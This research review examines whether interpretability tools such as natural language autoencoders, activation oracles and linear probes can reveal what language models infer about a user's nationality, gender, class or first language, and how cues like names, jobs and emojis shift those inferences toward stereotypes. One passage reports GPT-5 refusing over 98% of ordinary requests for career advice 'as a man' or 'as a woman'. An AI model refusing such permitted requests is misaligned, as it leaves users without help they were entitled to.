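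A decoder that answers questions has an advantage, because it can be asked about the user directly. Pan and colleagues' decoder, for example, can take the question "What biases does the LLM have of the user?" To train it, they put an instruction, such as to imagine being a pirate, before an ordinary prompt, and taught the decoder to answer questions about how the model would behave. They often gave it only the activations from the ordinary prompt, so that it could not simply read off the instruction. The trained decoder was 10.8 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4 at identifying personas that a model had secretly been told to adopt, even though GPT-4 had the full text of the conversation. An NLA, by contrast, may use its few snippets to describe grammar and topic and never mention the user, so the absence of "Russian" from a description is weak evidence that the model made no such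 inference.

An activation oracle's answers depend on how the question is worded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their own verbalisers into oracles and found that simple rewordings shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. In one case, they replaced an open question about why the assistant had given an answer with a question about whether it had acted out of ethical concern. Asking "Is the user Russian?" could likewise give different results from asking "What is the user's first language?" *Activation Oracles* (2025), which introduced the method, lists poor calibration among its limitations, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) points out that the answers are plain text with no indication of confidence. A guess that the user is Russian therefore looks the same as a confident reading.

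Removing the question addresses the problem of suggestion, but not text inversion. Bazzani and Mossing's results show that an NLA could get most of the reward by copying recent text. They trained a reconstructor to rebuild activations from only the last twelve tokens of the text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that received twelve consecutive activations. That NLA copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, while the standard version copied 2.8.

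Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their NLAs cannot copy everything, because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and the training passages were longer. This limit does not prevent copying early in a chat message, where the word "Russian" in a description is most surprising. At the sixth word, everything the user has written fits into half a line.

Work on a similar method also suggests that a verbaliser still guesses when it isn't asked a question. In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, Chalnev describes a verbaliser and reconstructor that he developed independently. He found the outputs plausible but thought they were mostly guesses about the surrounding text.

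*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two models. One rebuilds the source text from an activation without access to the question, and the other answers the question using only the rebuilt text. If the answer is "Russian" and nothing in the rebuilt text points to Russia, the second model must have guessed. This makes text inversion an explicit step, so the method is better suited to finding out what text a model was given than what it inferred. Even then, the best version scored only about 0.64 out of 1 on questions about passages of up to 64 tokens. A single activation preserves a text poorly, which limits what a verbaliser can recover from longer messages.

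### The native-language test

To check whether descriptions are right about a writer's origin, researchers need texts by people whose origin they know. Bazzani and Mossing used English essays by writers whose known first language was one of nine. When asked to name that language, Qwen3-8B was more accurate using NLA descriptions of its own activations than using the essay itself, for almost every wording of the question. Random guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

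The activations came from layer 24, at five positions in each essay. The verbaliser wrote eight descriptions of each activation, so Qwen answered from forty descriptions per essay.

The result was the same for two other attributes, a blogger's age group (901 posts, three groups) and the period when a book was written (996 excerpts from 1700 to 1920, three eras). Bazzani and Mossing chose all three attributes because they should help a model predict the next word but a chat assistant has probably never been trained to state them. They call this latent knowledge, which is knowledge that a model holds but cannot or will not report.

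The result is hard to explain by text inversion, in which the verbaliser recovers fragments of the essay from the activations and guesses from those. The verbaliser began as a copy of Qwen3-8B and received five activations, while Qwen had the entire essay. If it had been guessing from fragments with the same skill as Qwen, it should have done worse than Qwen.

Training taught the verbaliser to list whatever helps to predict a text, which could have made it a better judge of writers than the chat model it came from. Pooling the guesses in forty descriptions could also have improved the answers. One could test for both effects by training another copy of Qwen to write similar descriptions from the essays alone and having Qwen answer from those. If it did equally well, the original test would provide no evidence that the activations had contributed anything beyond the text.

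Bazzani and Mossing then tried to improve the NLA. They gave the verbaliser activations from layers 8 to 35 at once, added a learned summary of earlier positions, and ended with a short training phase in which Claude rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. To compare versions, they had Claude identify which native language the descriptions gave for the author. Together, the changes improved results on most of their evaluations. The exceptions they name are the blogger's age and a test of whether a misleading hint had caused an error, so results for native language improved. The summary of earlier positions helped most with identifying a book's period.

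Longer training made the descriptions less reliable. Scores on a book's period rose early and then fell, even while reconstruction kept improving. The verbaliser had apparently learned to include other content that helped more with reconstructing the activation, and information about the writer could be lost in the same way.

Rewarding true claims throughout training also made the descriptions vague. The Korean event at Cornell became an academic event involving Korean language or culture, "likely university setting". That is safer than naming the wrong university, but the same tendency would turn "Thai speaker" into "non-native speaker". The reward also ignored any claim that Claude could not check, including claims about the author's intentions or the model's inner state. It therefore directly discouraged made-up universities, but not made-up claims about what the model believed about the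 user.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the difficulty comes from the training objective. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs a description that distinguishes it from others, but the description doesn't have to explain correctly what the activation does.

Their example is a description with two parts. One lists words that set off the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the other claims that the model is choosing to soften bad news. The list may be enough to locate the activation. The claim could then be false without affecting the score, because the objective measures how closely the vector can be rebuilt from the description, not whether the description is true. Even replacing the claim with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class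 would change the score only as far as the new words moved the rebuilt vector.

Šekrst and Geld reinterpret the deletion results of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues without reporting new experiments. Deleting a related false claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld argue that if the reconstructor were sensitive to truth, deleting any false claim should have the same effect. The results are what one would expect if the reconstructor responds to how closely related a claim is, since true claims are usually the most closely related. They add that every deleted claim was about the text, so the experiment never tested a claim about what the model was doing.

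In the Russian case, the argument separates the word "Russian" from the sentence around it. The word may well locate the activation. "The user is a native speaker of Russian", "this text was translated from Russian" and "the reply will be in Russian" all contain it and might all lead to a similar score, even though they make different claims about the model.

How similar the scores would be is an empirical question. The reconstructor is also a language model, and it normally produces different vectors for different sentences. Šekrst and Geld accept that editing a description can change the model's behaviour. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rewarded" with "penalised" in descriptions of a model that had been told even numbers earn a reward, and the model then gave more odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld think this shows that the word picks out a state that matters for the answer,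 but leaves open whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition to give a certain answer.

One proposed test is to edit only the part of the description that explains the state and check whether the rebuilt activation changes. For the Russian message, a researcher would replace "the user is" with "the reply will be" and keep "Russian". If the rebuilt activation doesn't change, reconstruction is no evidence for the explanation. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two rebuilt activations and see whether the model behaves as the explanation predicts.

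Šekrst and Geld's conclusion is harsher than the evidence requires. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use descriptions to find hypotheses and other methods to test them, which worked well in the search for faulty training data. But Šekrst and Geld are right that such testing is hardest where it matters most. A researcher can look up a writer's nationality, but there is no record of what the model inferred about the writer. So even a description that gives the correct nationality may come from the verbaliser rather than the activation.

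### Checking one claim about a user's origin

One specific claim is that, at the word "sitting" in the message about the sleeping mother, the model inferred that the writer was a native speaker of Russian.

The easiest check is whether "Russian" recurs across descriptions. A researcher would generate several descriptions at "sitting" and at the words around it, count how many mention "Russian", and then do the same for similar messages by writers from elsewhere. The count means little without this comparison, because the verbaliser might often produce "Russian" whoever wrote the message.

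Editing the prompt tests what the description depends on. Swapping "vodka" for "champagne" cannot help here, because "vodka" comes after "sitting" and so cannot affect the activation at "sitting". A more useful edit would change the words before "sitting" but not "sitting" itself, for example by adding "My" before "Mom". If "Russian" then disappeared from the description, the missing "My" in the original prompt would be a plausible cue. This result alone would not rule out text inversion, because the verbaliser could have recovered the altered words from the activation.

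It therefore matters to check the description with a second method, preferably one with little ability to interpret text itself. Anthropic's sparse autoencoder provided such a check when its Russia feature fired early in the message. A linear probe could do the same, and steering could show whether the signal affects the reply. Even if a Russia feature matches the description, the signal could still be about the writer, the text or the reply.

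Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report a text-only baseline for this message. This check would give a language model the words up to "sitting", without any activation, and ask for the same kind of description. The best model to use is the checkpoint from which the verbaliser was copied, since it may have learned from the same faulty examples. Jakkli and colleagues also recommend running the describing model with no activation, which would show how often it writes "Russian" by default.

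If the text-only model never mentioned Russian, the verbaliser's mention of it probably did not come from recovering the text. If the text-only model did mention Russian, the target model might still have made the same inference, but the description would no longer be evidence of it, and the sparse autoencoder would be the only support for the claim.

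## Can a simple probe read nationality or class from activations?

A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of activations, so unlike a verbaliser, it can't recover a few words of the message and reason from them. But it will use anything in its training examples that correlates with the label. Probes for social class have reached 97% accuracy, but a classifier that doesn't use the model does almost as well on the same conversations. Probes for nationality are rare, and the most direct one recovered a nationality that the researchers had put in the prompt.

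### Four attributes and a dashboard

In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested whether Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta, represents its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They needed thousands of conversations with users whose attributes they knew, but real ones were scarce, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play the users. A typical role was a person of lower, middle or upper socioeconomic status asking a chatbot for help. This produced between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations for each attribute.

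Chen and colleagues first included non-binary users in the role-play. They later explained that they dropped them because the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers confused non-binary identity with sexual orientation. A model playing a member of a group evidently writes what it associates with that group.

The researchers trained two kinds of probe. Reading probes use activations taken after an added question to the model about the user, and they were right 94% to 98% of the time. Control probes, which the researchers used for steering, use activations from the end of the user's own message and were right 91% to 96% of the time.

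They then built a dashboard beside the chat window that showed the current estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and updated them as the conversation went on. Users could also change an estimate, and the software would steer the model to match. In a user study, participants liked seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased answers.

In their 2025 follow-up, Chen and colleagues trained probes on several open models and again found that the activations separated synthetic users of different groups. They also tried the probes on Reddit comments by real people who had reported their gender. With no further training, the probes were right 89.5% of the time.

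Accuracy over a whole dataset is a poor guide to what a dashboard would show for one message. In an example from *What gives you away*, a forum post about a replication on another model, the gender probe put the probability of a male user at 0.94 for a neutral message. The phrase "dad of three" raised this to 0.996, and "mum of three" lowered it to 0.50. Each phrase moved the sum that the probe converts into a probability by 2.75, in opposite directions, so the probe was equally sensitive to both. But it started so far towards "male" that an explicit mention of motherhood only brought it to even odds.

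That starting point could reflect a default in the model, or it could come from the probe's constant b, which depends on the conversations used to fit the probe. A probe for nationality would need the same check, because a reading of "American" means little if the probe gives it to every message without a cue.

### How much do the words give away?

The conversations that Chen and colleagues used are public, so anyone can test how well the wording alone predicts the attributes. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) counted the words, word pairs and short character sequences in each conversation, gave less weight to the common ones, and trained a linear classifier on these counts without using a language model. The table compares its accuracy with the published accuracy of the probes.

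| Attribute | Always guessing the largest group | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (four groups) | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender (two groups) | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education (three groups) | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status (three groups) | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

All four reading probes score within the wording classifier's 95% confidence interval. All four control probes score below the classifier's measured accuracy, although the one for gender is within the interval. For socioeconomic status, the reading probe beats the classifier by one percentage point. Garg tested on a fifth of the conversations, so that is a difference of six to nine conversations.

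The control probes are arguably the fairer test. A reading probe uses the activation after the model has processed a question about the user, so it may pick up an inference that the model made only because of the question. A control probe uses an activation without that question, and it never outperformed the word counts.

The same counts taken from the user's turns alone did about as well, at 0.91 to 0.98. The role-played user's text therefore contained enough cues for the classifier to work without the assistant's replies.

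Garg puts such comparisons on a common scale by placing each probe score between two reference points. T is the prediction target, I is the model's full input, and O is a restricted description of that input, which the researcher should choose before looking at the scores.

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T | O) is the variation in T that remains once O is known. The floor is therefore the share of the variation that an ideal predictor could explain from O alone, and the ceiling is the share it could explain from everything. The gap between them is the headroom, the range in which a probe can show that the model adds something to O. The fraction of it that a probe recovers is

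U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe can score below the floor, as the control probes do. For categorical attributes, such as gender, the score is accuracy instead of explained variation.

Nobody can calculate either reference point exactly for real text. The wording classifier estimates the floor, and a better classifier would raise that estimate and lower U. Garg sets the ceiling to 1, which assumes that every conversation contains enough information to identify the user's group with certainty. If some conversations don't, the true ceiling is lower and a positive U should be higher.

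For gender, the published figures give

U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25

For gender, the rounded accuracies of 0.94 and 0.92 give a U of 0.25, but Garg reports 0.27. The difference comes from rounding, which has a large effect when the floor is this close to 1. Accuracies that round to 0.94 and 0.92 are compatible with any U from about 0.13 to 0.35. For socioeconomic status, the rounded figures also give 0.25, but Garg reports 0.14. Sampling error has an even larger effect, since the confidence interval for the gender floor runs from 0.89 to 0.94, which would put U anywhere between 0 and 0.45. Comparing the raw scores is more sensible for these probes, as Garg also recommends.

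Garg concludes that the published accuracies cannot establish that the language model has a model of the user, but does not claim that it lacks one. The conversations were written to reflect each attribute, so their text reveals the label. A proper test would need data in which the wording does not give the attribute away.

A probe can't recover information about a user that isn't in the text, because the model has only the text to go on. But the probe can be tested on cues that take general knowledge to interpret. A word-count classifier learns only from its few thousand training conversations, so if none of them mentions a food bank or a ski chalet, it can't use those words as cues. A language model has been trained on many examples of them and can roughly predict who uses them. The simplest way to get such cues is to train on one kind of text and test on another.

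Garg gives a clear example of such a test, using probes from earlier work that detect whether a statement is true. After training on comparisons between two numbers, the wording classifier scored 0.49 on statements about Spanish vocabulary, which is about chance, while the probes scored 0.97. Geography probes also beat a spelling baseline at world scale. The spelling of a place name explained 61% of the variation in the place's location, and probes on two sizes of Llama-2 explained 88% and 91%. This is encouraging for nationality, because if a user mentions a suburb of Almaty, the model can probably locate it even if the probe's training data never included it. Within New York City, though, the probes did no better than the spelling, so success at one scale does not always carry over to a finer one.

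Garg trained a classifier to infer user attributes from the wording of conversations in which GPT-3.5 played the user. When Llama-2-Chat played the user instead, the classifier scored 0.76 for gender, 0.88 for age and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. Part of what it had learned was evidently the style of the model that wrote the conversations. Chen and colleagues published no scores for this transfer. If a probe still reached 0.94 for gender, it would close (0.94 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76), or three-quarters, of the gap between the classifier's score and a perfect score. That would be much better evidence than the original result.

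The Reddit comments come closest to such a test, because the probes were trained only on role-played users. A word-count classifier trained the same way would probably lose a good deal of accuracy on Reddit comments, and if so, the probes' 89.5% would be impressive. But the poster by Chen and colleagues reports no baseline for the Reddit data, and comments that mention "my husband" or "my girlfriend" make the task easier for any method.

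### Real users are harder to read

A probe has little room to improve on the baseline when the baseline is already high or the best achievable accuracy is low. In the role-played conversations, the baseline was almost as high as the best achievable accuracy. In ordinary conversations, the best achievable accuracy may be lower, because a person who asks how to thicken a sauce hasn't revealed much about their schooling.

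Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, trained probes on conversations by real people who had reported their own demographic details. They used PRISM, which contains 8,011 conversations by 1,500 participants from 75 countries. They also used 26,521 English conversations from the Community Alignment Dataset, by 1,220 participants in India and the United States. They ran the conversations through Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B and trained probes on the last token's activation at every layer. No person's conversations appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe could not score well by recognising an individual's style.

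They measured success by macro F1. Each group's F1 score combines the share of users the probe assigns to the group who belong there and the share of the group's members it finds. Macro F1 is the plain average of these scores, so a small group counts as much as a large one.

In some of the later layers, the probes usually beat both random guessing and always choosing the largest group, but not by much. With all groups included, the highest scores were around 0.4, and for Gemma on the Community Alignment Dataset they mostly stayed below 0.3. In an easier version of the task, with two groups of equal size, the best probes reached about 0.7, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing.

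English proficiency, which is related to native language, gave the highest scores. The balanced version compared native speakers with non-native speakers who were not fluent, so it left out fluent non-native speakers, who are harder to classify. The researchers also trained probes for region of birth and region of residence, and the balanced version of these compared Europe with the Americas. Because proficiency scored highest, the region probes cannot have scored above about 0.7 on this coarse distinction.

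The fall from 0.97 to 0.7 doesn't exactly measure the effect of using real data, because Chen and colleagues tested a different model and their reading probes had the benefit of a question about the user. Still, the differences between the two kinds of conversation would all tend to raise scores on the role-played ones. The role-players were asked to sound like members of a group, and they drew on a language model's idea of that group. In some conversations, Llama-2-Chat wrote the user's lines, and the researchers then probed activations from the same family of models. In effect, the same two models wrote both the training and the test conversations.

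Real participants had no reason to display their background, and the researchers who collected these data often chose the subject for them. In about 61% of the PRISM conversations, the researchers had asked for a controversial subject or a discussion of the participant's values. In three-quarters of the Community Alignment conversations, the participant started from a ready-made opening prompt. In one of these prompts, the user says they love coffee and asks for cafés in Pondicherry, India. A probe or model that treated those words as evidence about the participant could easily be wrong, because the participant didn't write them.

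Low scores could therefore mean either that the models failed to infer what the conversations revealed or that the conversations revealed little. The two baselines don't distinguish between these explanations, because neither is a ceiling or a text floor. A capable model's score on the full text gives a rough estimate of the ceiling. When Neplenbroek and colleagues had Kimi K2.6, a much larger open model, choose the user's attributes from a list, it did better than always naming the largest group on only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency. That fits the second explanation, but Kimi also named the largest groups too often, so a better-adjusted model might have inferred more from the same text.

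Country may be easier to infer from more text. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B read real users' chat histories, with personal details removed, and predicted each user's country of residence. It reached a weighted F1 of 0.86, and its answers usually settled within the first 5% of a user's history. The model was prompted rather than probed, but its score shows that the text contained information about country. Weighted F1 gives more weight to countries with many users, however, and the model mistook roughly a quarter of the Nigerian users and half of the Pakistani users for Americans or Britons.

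Differences in topic could also confound a country probe trained on real conversations. In PRISM, Neplenbroek and colleagues found that participants in the Americas were more likely than others to discuss abortion, and participants in Africa were more likely to discuss relationships. A probe could separate some regions by subject alone, even if the model had inferred nothing about the person. Its score would be repeatable, but would fall sharply on users who all asked about the same thing.

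### British and Chinese personas

Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) study nationality directly in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*. They had Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model from Google, write introductions to research articles in the role of a British or a Chinese academic. They combined 45 requests with six personas, three of each nationality, to get 270 texts of about 210 words each. The personas also varied in role (student or postdoctoral researcher) and language of instruction.

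For each text, the researchers averaged the activations at each layer over all the tokens the model had generated, then trained a probe to tell British from Chinese. At layer 18 of 35, the probe was 96.8% accurate in cross-validation and correctly classified all 54 texts in a separate test set.

They checked this result with several controls. When they shuffled the nationality labels, accuracy fell to 49.9%, so the probe wasn't flexible enough to fit just anything. They also trained the probe on one family of requests and tested it on another. It was right at least 84% of the time in five of the six combinations, but only 59% of the time when trained on basic requests and tested on theoretical ones. They also trained a classifier on the words of the generated texts, much like the one used for Chen and colleagues' data, and it was right only 37.1% of the time.

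These results do not show that the model inferred a nationality, because the prompt assigned it a British or Chinese identity. Every token the model generated afterwards could draw on that assignment through attention, so the probe may have recovered little more than a copy of the word "British" or "Chinese".

The word classifier could not reveal this because it received only the generated text, not the prompt. If O includes the prompt, searching for the two nationality words identifies the nationality every time. The floor is then 1 and the headroom is 0, so no probe score could show an inference. Jackson and colleagues argue that the signal can't be reduced to the wording of the prompt. Their transfer test supports this for the 45 requests, which changed between training and testing, but not for the persona clause, which appeared in both.

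The 37.1% is also odd, because a classifier that finds nothing should score close to 50%. The likely cause is the design of the data. Each request produced three British texts and three Chinese ones, all on the same subject and probably with much of the same vocabulary. If one British text goes into the test set while the other five stay in training, that vocabulary appears in three Chinese training texts but only two British ones, so the classifier tends to label the test text Chinese. Garg warns against using a floor well below chance because it means that the cues have reversed between training and testing. Keeping all six texts from a request in the same set, either training or test, would fix the problem. Until someone does that, how much the wording reveals about nationality remains uncertain.

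The experiment does show that a model can retain an assigned nationality throughout a passage of academic prose that barely reveals it. Jackson and colleagues compared the British and Chinese texts sentence by sentence and found no significant differences in grammar or cautious phrasing. They did find some around the tokens where the probe's output was strongest. Hedging words such as "may" were somewhat more common there in the British texts (3.4% against 2.3%), and the Chinese texts had more vocabulary about globalisation.

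The p-values for the second comparison overstate the evidence. The researchers had used the probe to pick those positions as typical of one nationality, so some difference between them was expected. They also treated 6,961 short stretches of text as independent observations, although these came from only 270 texts and often from the same places at different layers.

The personas were also assigned to the assistant, not the user. A chat model may use similar or quite different activations when it plays a Chinese academic and when it takes its user for one. A researcher could test this by training the probe on assigned personas and applying it to messages by real British and Chinese academics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took a similar approach to gender and race, training probes on users who stated their attributes and testing them on names and occupations.

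### Country and first language in real messages

No published study appears to have trained a linear probe for nationality on messages from real users whose citizenship the researchers knew. Several similar studies differ in one important respect.

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, used probes to identify the country a text described, not the user's country. They collected 4,334 statements about customs in 22 countries, removed the country names, and trained a probe on the activations of Gemma-2-9B to predict each custom's country. It reached a macro F1 of 53.2%, against 4.5% for guessing. A perfect score was impossible because many statements, such as "tea is popular", fit several countries. Scores were highest in the later layers but stayed above 30% throughout the network.

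The model's activations distinguish a Greek custom from a Turkish one fairly well, though a word-count classifier might do so too. They may not distinguish a Greek user from a Turkish one, which makes the customs probe a useful control for probes meant to detect users' nationality. If such a probe gives the same answers as the customs probe on chat messages, it has learned what people write about rather than their nationality.

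Researchers have mostly studied native language with methods other than probes. *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities* (2026) uses the probabilities a model assigns to the words of a text, which are outputs rather than activations. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* relies on prompting and fine-tuning. The prompted models often labelled polished academic English as the work of native speakers, so the researchers instructed them to look for subtle traces of another language and to use the label "English" only with strong evidence. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on papers by authors of known background. Fine-tuning can produce a good classifier, but because it changes the model, its success doesn't show that the original model represented the author's native language.

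The remaining evidence comes from the proficiency probes of Neplenbroek and colleagues and from Bazzani and Mossing's essay test, in which written descriptions of activations helped Qwen3-8B name the writer's first language. The second result suggests that a probe for native language should work on essays. Nobody knows how much better it would do than a word-count classifier, which can use errors that are more common among speakers of one language just by counting words.

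The data for a direct test exist. The Community Alignment Dataset records whether a participant was in India or the United States, and many participants share the same opening prompt, so a researcher could hold the first message constant and test whether a probe can detect country from the rest of the conversation. PRISM records region of birth and region of residence separately. If enough participants have moved between regions, a probe could be trained on people who live in the region where they were born and tested on people who have moved. Its predictions for people born in Europe who now live in the Americas, for example, would show whether it had learned to detect where people come from or where they live.

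## Which cues trigger the inference, and does it follow stereotypes?

A first name, a job or a single emoji can change a model's estimate of who is writing. Researchers have studied this mainly for gender, race and class, with two kinds of experiment. In one, they train probes on messages from users who state these attributes, then apply the probes to messages that only hint at them. In the other, they change one feature of an ordinary message and measure how much a probe's output changes. The estimates often follow real differences between groups, but they can still be stereotypes if the model gives a cue too much weight or doesn't account for how rare a group is.

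### Names, jobs and hobbies

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ran the first kind of experiment on four open models: Magistral 24B from France, Qwen3 14B from China, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, and OLMo2-1B, a small model from an American non-profit that also publishes its training text. They wrote 2,500 prompts in which a user stated a gender (male or female), a race (Black or White) and a class (rich or poor). Each prompt also mentioned someone with a different attribute, such as a poor user's rich neighbour, so the probes had to learn which attributes belonged to the user. Another 500 prompts were ordinary questions without personal details. They translated a quarter of all the prompts into ten other languages.

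They trained the probes on the last token's activation and measured success by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random member of one group higher than a random member of the other. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The probes' AUC was above 0.98 for all three attributes in the larger models and above 0.92 in OLMo.

These scores are unsurprising because the prompts state the answer. The real test is a message such as "I work as a nanny", which shares almost no words with "I'm a woman". If a probe succeeds on that message, the association between nannies and women must come from the model.

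For names, the researchers used the 50 most common male and female first names in US records and the 50 most common surnames among Black and White Americans. With Magistral, the probes scored 0.989 for gender from first names and 0.984 for race from surnames. The other three models gave similar results.

To test jobs as a cue, the researchers had users mention one of 50 occupations and compared the probes' readings with US labour statistics. The table gives rank correlations, which equal 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

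| Model | Inferred gender and share of women in the job | Inferred class and hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.866 | 0.396 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.823 | 0.701 |
| Magistral 24B | 0.785 | 0.430 |

The researchers also compared the readings with an earlier survey in which 398 people in the United States rated 59 names, jobs, sports, foods, clothes, vehicles and kinds of music by gender, race and class. They kept only the pairs of items that the respondents clearly distinguished. GPT-OSS put 80.3% of these pairs in the same order as the respondents for gender and race, and 68.3% for class, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. It was barely above chance when ordering music and clothes by class.

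Few Americans would recognise some of GPT-OSS's associations as stereotypes. It placed a necklace closer to "male" than it did a suit, and jazz closer to "White" than it did bluegrass. So a probe can also pick up associations that people don't share.

With OLMo, the researchers could compare the model's inferences with its training text. In a sample of ten billion tokens, they found passages that mentioned the occupations and sports, and GPT-5 labelled the gender of the person in a thousand passages for each. The share of women in these passages correlated with the gender that OLMo inferred, at 0.795 for occupations and 0.776 for sports. This is consistent with the associations coming from the training text, but the researchers point out that a correlation can't establish it. Testing it would require retraining the model on altered text and checking whether its inferences changed.

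Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call the associations stereotypes, but most of their measures depend only on rank order, so those measures can't show whether a model exaggerates. Suppose women hold 40%, 50% and 60% of the jobs in three occupations, and a model puts the chance that the user is a woman at 1%, 50% and 99%. The rank correlation would be a perfect 1, although the model had turned mild differences into near-certainty.

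The results also concern American categories. The French and Chinese models matched American statistics and stereotypes too. The researchers attribute this to shared English-language training text. They did not test whether Magistral places French surnames as well as it places American ones.

### From race to a parent's country

In an experiment closer to nationality, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti asked the models to guess whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria, then steered along the direction that the race probe had learned. As they increased the steering strength, the answers moved steadily from Nigeria to France, and steering the other way reversed the change. The gender direction likewise moved guesses about the user's first name between Luna and Max, and the class direction moved guesses about their home between the South Bronx and Manhattan.

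The race direction therefore affects at least one guess about the user's origins. The link is a stereotype, as the researchers acknowledge, because a Black user's parents may well come from France. The question also allowed only two answers, one for each end of the direction. Race might have had much less influence if the model had been free to name any country, or if the message had contained other clues.

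The researchers then tested whether cues affect advice. They gave GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 200 pairs of jobs, each with one job associated with men and one with women, and asked which suited the user better. The prompt did not state the user's gender, but a line in the style of ChatGPT's memory feature named a sport the user played. When the probes classified that sport as male, GPT-5 chose the job associated with men 82.7% of the time.

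The paper describes its 62.5% figure for sports read as female in two ways. The results section calls it the share of jobs associated with men, while the methods section describes a count of stereotypical choices, which for these users would be jobs associated with women. The sport shifted GPT-5's choices by about 20 percentage points under the results section's description, or about 45 under the methods section's.

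When a user asked for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 refused more than 98% of the time and asked for more context. The researchers use the term "alignment gap" for a model that can pass a test of explicit bias while indirect cues still sway its answers. But they could not probe GPT-5 because its weights are not public, so the experiment doesn't show that it inferred a gender from the sport. It may associate boxing directly with certain jobs. The refusals also left no GPT-5 answers for comparison, so the researchers cite GPT-OSS's figures for users who stated their gender, 68.1% for men and 61.8% for women. This substitution makes their claim of equal stereotyping hard to assess.

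### One edit at a time

A sport or a job has many associations, so the post *What gives you away* isolates smaller cues by comparing pairs of messages that differ in one feature. Chen and colleagues had earlier done something similar by deleting single words and checking how a probe's prediction changed. The post's 520 pairs were made by editing 48 neutral messages about subjects such as travel, cooking and tech support. Probes on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, then estimated the user's age, gender, education, socioeconomic status and mood.

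| Edit | Attribute | Effect on the probe's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Adding one emoji | Gender | Changed from male to female in 15% of relevant messages, and never the other way |
| Adding one emoji | Socioeconomic status | Changed in 25% of pairs |
| Adding a luxury term such as "five-star" | Socioeconomic status | Changed in 6 of 10 pairs |
| Adding a budget term such as "cheapest" | Socioeconomic status | Changed in 1 of 16 pairs |
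| Making the grammar more complex | Education | Rose by around 17% |
| Using only lowercase or removing punctuation | Education | Fell to a lower category in 7% of pairs |
| Adding typos | Education | Fell to a lower category in 8% of cases, with one exception |
| Changing American to British spelling | All five | Almost none |

The emoji had the largest effect on gender. On average, it moved the probe's logit (the natural logarithm of the odds) by 0.62, compared with 0.035 for a random edit. A move of 0.62 multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.9. The emoji's position mattered little, since moving it from the end of the message to the middle kept 89% of the effect on gender and socioeconomic status.

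The study had no probe for nationality, so the result for British spelling doesn't show whether the model inferred where the writer was from. Writing "colour" instead of "color" is strong evidence of where someone learned to write but almost no evidence of their age or schooling, so a good estimate of either shouldn't change. The model may have represented the writer as British or Australian without any effect on the five attributes.

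The author wonders whether the difference between "five-star" and "cheapest" comes from the training text or from the people who rated the model's answers. A simpler explanation is that neutral messages are already closer to one boundary between categories. The same happens with gender, where the reading starts out strongly male and even "mum of three" only brings it to even odds. The number of changed categories therefore depends on the starting point as well as the strength of the cue.

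The author repeated all 520 comparisons on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B with newly trained probes. Across 50 combinations of edit and attribute, effect sizes correlated with those in the first model at 0.88 to 0.92. The effects had the same direction in all 31 combinations compared. Their sizes still varied, and in two of the models the standardised effect of an emoji on gender was less than half as large as in the first.

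This replication supports the general pattern, but the probes may share a flaw. They copy the design of Chen and colleagues, so they were probably all trained on the same role-played conversations. If the chatbots playing women in those conversations used more emojis than those playing men, every probe would learn to associate emojis with women, regardless of which model it was applied to. Counting the emojis in the public conversations would show whether they did. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes would be better for testing the same edits because they learned gender from explicit statements.

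### "My husband and I"

In *What gives you away*, the gender probe gave "My wife and I" a 0.95 probability of coming from a man, close to its result for a neutral question, and gave "My husband and I" 0.97. This puzzled readers. One objected that married gay men are hardly so much more likely than straight women to use the second phrase, and suspected that a small model was reacting to an explicitly male word.

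The author ran more tests and largely agreed. "My husband and I" consistently read as more male than "My wife and I", by about 0.56 logits, whereas "I have a husband" read as female. Mentions of a brother, a sister or a person with a gendered name also shifted the inference towards that person's gender. Mentions of a spouse had a weaker effect, which depended on the phrasing. The author assumed that larger models would not make this mistake but did not test any.

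Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) found a similar error in what models write. In *Failure of contextual invariance in gender inference with large language models*, they had models choose a pronoun for a person, then added a little context that should have made no difference. With the added context, the best predictor of the choice was the gender of a pronoun that referred to somebody else, and the link with cultural gender stereotypes weakened or disappeared.

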